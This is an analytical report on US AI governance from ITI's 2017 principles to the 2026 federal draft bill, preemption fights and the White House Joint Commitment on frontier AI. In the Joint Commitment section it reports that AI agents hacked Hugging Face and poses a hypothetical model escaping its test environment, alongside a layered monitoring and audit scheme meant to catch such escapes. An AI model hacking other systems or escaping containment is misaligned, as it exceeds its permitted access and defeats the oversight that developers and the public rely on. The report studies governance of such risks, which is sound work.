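In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of such a framework, the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it.

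The draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would face fines and court orders, and the Secretary of Commerce could write rules setting minimum quality standards. In return, the draft would preempt some state laws for three years. These duties went well beyond what ITI had proposed.

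| The June 2026 draft | ITI's earlier position |
|---|---|
| Large developers must publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks | Companies adopt NIST's voluntary framework; the government might write it into federal contracts |
| Third parties audit the developers | Companies attest to their own compliance and keep records of their risk assessments |
| Courts and regulators can impose fines and injunctions under a new law | Existing agencies and courts apply existing laws; Congress legislates only to fill gaps |
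| Federal law preempts some state AI laws for three years | Federal privacy law preempts state privacy laws; a unified federal framework covers AI |

ITI's president, Jason Oxman, described the draft as a way to "win the AI race", according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). The phrase is favourable, but it is unclear from it whether ITI accepts audits and fines in exchange for preemption. Flynn testified a week after the draft came out and didn't mention it or preemption. He warned in general terms that rules for AI models would also affect cloud companies and chipmakers, all of which ITI represents.

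Flynn did ask Congress to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, into law and increase its funding. The draft would do both, with $100 million a year for three years. It would also formally establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data and could accept private donations. ITI had been asking for wider access to such resources since 2017.

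Flynn also praised an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. ITI was thus willing to support government access to its members' technology, at least when the access was voluntary and didn't involve source code. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not judge how thorough the testing was.

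### Should federal law displace state law?

Companies have a reasonable case for preemption. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so conflicting state laws could force it to make several versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. The fixed costs of learning fifty sets of rules would again be hardest on small firms. Preemption is also compatible with ITI's 2017 view that no single approach would suit every application. Congress could write different rules for hospitals and banks and still make each set uniform across the country.

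Opponents doubted that companies would give up enough in exchange. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of organisations told congressional leaders that the proposal was centred on a ban on state regulation. They liked some of its other provisions, such as workforce training and transparency for the largest developers, but argued that Congress could pass those separately. The Senate had already rejected preemption by 99 votes to 1, and Congress had later removed a similar measure from the annual defence bill. The draft would override only some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so "ban" is somewhat too broad. Industry and labour groups also opposed the proposal, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

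The draft's history supports the states. Trahan's office said the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. If Congress had preempted those laws a few years earlier, it would have had no working examples to copy. The three-year limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because new risks could appear while states were unable to respond.

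Preemption also matters less to the public if the federal rules are strong. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, ITI's partner in the 2024 letter, proposed binding federal safety standards for each developer's framework. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) combines these standards with assurance and transparency, so that people outside the frontier labs can also judge whether the standards are still adequate.

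By late November the tech industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal "floor", a national minimum that states may exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, was leading the campaign for a single rulebook instead.

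On 7 December ITI announced a federal safety framework for frontier AI, in time for the new Congress. ITI (2026) presented it as the technology industry's proposal for a "unified regulatory approach". In 2017 ITI had asked governments to be cautious about any new AI law, but now it was offering to help shape one. "Unified" could mean a federal minimum that lets states pass stricter laws, or a single rulebook that prevents them from doing so.

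## How were the Principles received, and what became of self-governance?

Press reaction in October 2017 depended largely on which part of the document a reporter led with. Axios led with the industry's pledge, while Gizmodo led with the requests to governments. Stanford CIS reposted part of the Gizmodo article as *Powerful Lobby Group Wants to Keep AI Unregulated*, and *Washington told 'No AI regulation' by big IT vendors* (Flood, 2017) gave British readers a similar account. Both headlines overstate ITI's position, since it had asked governments to be cautious about new laws and to look first at the tools they already had. But the suspicion behind the headlines was common. Gizmodo called the Principles self-serving and saw them as an attempt to delay regulation that would come anyway.

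### Patrick Lin's objection

The most careful criticism came from Patrick Lin, who directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University. Lin conceded a good deal to ITI, telling Gizmodo that a government that regulates too early may bet on the wrong standards, which would be terrible for commercialization, and that unnecessary rules create barriers to innovation. With self-driving cars, he said, some people wanted standards soon so that manufacturers would agree on safety-critical functions and gain some protection from liability, while others thought nobody yet knew enough to write them.

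Lin disagreed with ITI first over public safety, which he weighed alongside commercial success. He thought that little or no regulation of self-driving cars, or of systems that help decide criminal sentences and bank loans, would be bad for society. He wanted governments to consider each technology on its merits rather than favor or oppose rules by default.

Lin described self-regulation, "the ITI approach", as a middle path between state regulation and none, but he thought it a poor one because it meant "letting the fox guard the henhouse". He argued that nobody could punish a company that didn't comply, and that the public might learn even less than it would from a government regulator. He added that the industry was full of start-ups and untrained individuals who would never all sign up to a voluntary code, whereas a law would bind them. He also saw an inconsistency in the industry's message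 that AI would change everything but the public need not worry about it. Even so, he thought self-regulation might be better than no regulation or uninformed regulation.

The point about enforcement was right, since the Principles included no penalties. The point about start-ups is now weaker for the most capable models, because only a few companies can afford to build them. It still applies to the many smaller firms that build products on those models.

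Associations Now reported "mixed reviews", but the only critic it quoted by name was Lin, and the quotation came from his interview with Gizmodo. Flood and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also drew on that interview. Much of the expert criticism therefore came from a single interview with one philosopher, and its repetition is not evidence of a consensus.

### The case against regulators

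The Next Web's *US government is clueless about AI* (2017) sided with ITI on the day of the release. It argued that the average politician lacks the education or experience to regulate machine learning, and that restrictions could make the United States lose its race with China and its military superiority. It also argued that developers already knew about bias in their systems and needed time to fix it. Meanwhile, it suggested, public agencies could stop using "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can explain, for high-stakes work such as criminal justice and welfare. The AI Now Institute, a research group, had recommended this.

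The complaint about politicians is weaker than it looks, because legislators don't understand aircraft engines either, and they delegate the technical rules to agencies that hire people who do. The proposed alternative also needs the expertise that the article said the government lacked, since an agency can't refuse black-box software unless someone there can recognise it. The proposal would not help a person whose bank used an opaque system to refuse a loan, but it was stricter than anything ITI had promised about interpretability.

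*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, shared ITI's view that uses of AI vary too much for a single set of rules, and favoured rules for each sector. But it also concluded that Europe probably needed additional regulation, because existing laws left a gap. Most discrimination laws protect specific characteristics, such as skin colour, but an AI system can treat people unfairly by sorting them into new categories that don't correlate with any of these.

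### What the scholarly surveys measured

By 2018 so many organisations had published AI principles that researchers began to count and classify them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 such documents, including ITI's, with 88% released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18 and private-sector alliances four. ITI, an association of companies, best fits the last category. Twenty-four of the documents addressed the issuer's own members or staff or others within its sphere of activity. ITI's Principles had a wider audience, with one part addressed to the industry and the next to governments.

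*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 proposals and put ITI's in a group of 13 from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations. The industry group contained ten documents from individual companies such as Google, Microsoft and SAP. A trade association can reasonably count as a non-profit by its legal form, but the label is misleading about its interests. This matters because the paper then compared the groups and found that corporations wrote relatively often about collaboration and less about security and privacy. ITI spoke for many corporations, but its principles were counted with those of academia and non-profits.

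A survey that uses their method can reveal little about behaviour. They chose keywords for ten topics, added words with similar meanings, and marked a topic as covered if any of these appeared in a text. "Partnership" is a keyword for collaboration, so a request for public money under the heading "public-private partnership" would count as attention to collaboration. "Accountability" is also a keyword, so ITI's offer to help "inform a reasonable accountability framework" would cover that topic as fully as a promise to compensate victims.

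Jobin and colleagues read the documents more closely and found transparency in 73 of the 84 and fairness in 68, but the documents differed widely on what these words meant and who should act on them. Few defined responsibility or accountability. Proposals to achieve transparency through audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. ITI fits this pattern, since it predicted an important role for interpretability tools but did not offer to let anyone inspect a system.

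Both surveys still measure the wording of published principles. Learning how a company's products perform for different groups of people requires testing the products, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face-analysis software in August 2018. They found differences between Amazon, IBM and Microsoft that nobody could have predicted from a survey of published principles.

### Ethics washing, and whether soft rules lead to law

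Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical statements to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Jobin and colleagues reported a similar suspicion, that companies issue high-level principles to turn a social problem into a technical one or to avoid regulation altogether.

An opinion article in Quartz compared corporate AI ethics bodies of 2016 and 2017, namely DeepMind's ethics group and the Partnership on AI, with the American tobacco industry's "Frank Statement" of 1954, which announced a research committee led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by distinguished outsiders. Researchers have since linked the success of that campaign for self-regulation to millions of deaths. The comparison is only partly fair to ITI, because the tobacco companies used their committee to cast doubt on the harm their product did, whereas ITI acknowledged bias and possible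 job losses in its Principles. The article's stronger argument was that when ethical standards are voluntary, a company can ignore the ones that cost it money and gain an advantage over rivals that comply.

Ethics washing is hard to prove because it is partly a claim about motive. One useful test is how an association responds when a legislator proposes to make the association's voluntary commitments mandatory. ITI committed the industry to bias testing in 2017, yet in 2023 it opposed a privacy bill's requirement that companies evaluate their algorithms. It may have objected more to how the requirement was drafted than to the requirement itself. Even so, this opposition is stronger evidence of ethics washing than anything else in ITI's record, including the wording of the Principles.

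The usual reply is that voluntary rules come first and legislators learn from them what to require. In *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI counted developers' voluntary commitments to the White House among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework. It wanted the larger choices made through democratic processes, and it proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law.

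This reply is plausible where companies have tried out a specific practice, such as a safety test, and can show legislators its cost and the problems it finds. It is less plausible for the Principles, which contained little that a legislator could copy apart from the clause on bias testing. The reply also assumes that a legislature will eventually act.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

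In May 2026 the White House was considering government oversight of pre-release tests on powerful models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, took this as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (statement published in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). By the end of September the White House had chosen self-regulation instead.

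On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the safety push behind it began after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

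The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
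2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Suppose a model in training escapes its test environment. The monitoring should detect the escape, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed and whether engineers have repaired it. The outside auditor can then judge whether the monitoring would catch the next attempt. If managers would rather release the model on time than fix the fault, the directors on the committee should hear about it from someone other than those managers.

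The third layer is the largest advance on 2017 but the least finished. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the companies did not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope that excludes the main risks, and receive a favourable report. Another could pay for a thorough assessment, and both would have kept the same commitment. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the gap is real. Financial auditing commonly addresses such problems by disclosing commercial ties and having outsiders review the auditor's work.

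| | The Principles, 2017 | The Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | "We" and "industry", with no company named in the commitments | Six named companies, each with an executive's signature |
| Most specific duty | Test for potential bias before and throughout deployment | Monitor frontier models for named risks, check the controls and fix faults |
| Outside checks | None | An external auditor or evaluator, with no definition of independence |
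| Who receives bad news | Nobody specified | An independent committee of the board |
| Sanctions | None | None announced |

The Joint Commitment is narrower in some ways. It covers dangerous capabilities and loss of control in frontier models, so a biased loan-scoring system would fall largely outside it. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, all ITI members in 2017, did not sign it, nor did any developer from outside the United States.

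Neither document carries a penalty for noncompliance. Trump called the new one "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That matters because the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Such a case would be easier to bring over a missing audit than over ITI's promise to take unspecified "steps" against misuse.

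### Binding standards or a voluntary start

In a letter to the Senate thirteen days before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked for much stronger measures (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and require independent audits, and they wanted a federal minimum that left states free to go further. They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary steps towards transparency but argued that the companies decided how far these went, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following even their own safety commitments.

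The Joint Commitment provided for outside audits but didn't make them mandatory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, defended it as a start, and Zuckerberg told reporters it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the document a positive step in many ways, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI open.

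Huang's argument works only if customers can tell a safe developer from a careless one. They can't do that yet if two audits with the same name may differ as much as Desai describes.

Trump's own defence resembled The Next Web's in 2017. He said that the models are very complex and that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. But the companies had just agreed to let outside auditors assess their controls. If an auditor the company hires can do this, complexity is a poor reason to exclude one the government appoints.

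Speed is a better argument for the voluntary route. Six companies could start work on their controls at once, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Doing so would answer the charge of ethics washing, but Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Of these, liability was already a concern for the companies. In its prospectus, which Duball quotes, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

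Government involvement doesn't guarantee the openness Lin hoped for, either. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocates had to ask the White House to publish its own voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

Anthropic had left ITI before it signed the Joint Commitment. It left because of a dispute over chip exports, which was unrelated to the Principles. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that in early September 2026 ITI urged the House and Senate armed services committees to remove three bills from the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review export licences for sensitive chips bound for adversarial nations. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press American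 allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic supported all three and ended its membership.

ITI's spokesperson attributed the departure to the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills and said the membership was "aligned". A broad consensus evidently doesn't require every member to agree. An association needs a single position to take to Congress, and a member that disagrees can argue internally, stay quiet while the association lobbies in its name, or leave. The members had different interests here, since Nvidia, an ITI member, sells AI chips and benefits from a larger export market, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese AI labs.

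Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much influence by leaving. Three weeks later it signed the Joint Commitment alongside Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, all ITI members.

Anthropic left because it wanted a stricter law than the other members did, unlike the chemical firms, which apparently resigned to avoid improving. It had also split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. By the time ITI proposed its federal framework for frontier AI in December, ITI had therefore lost a member that might have pressed for tougher terms.
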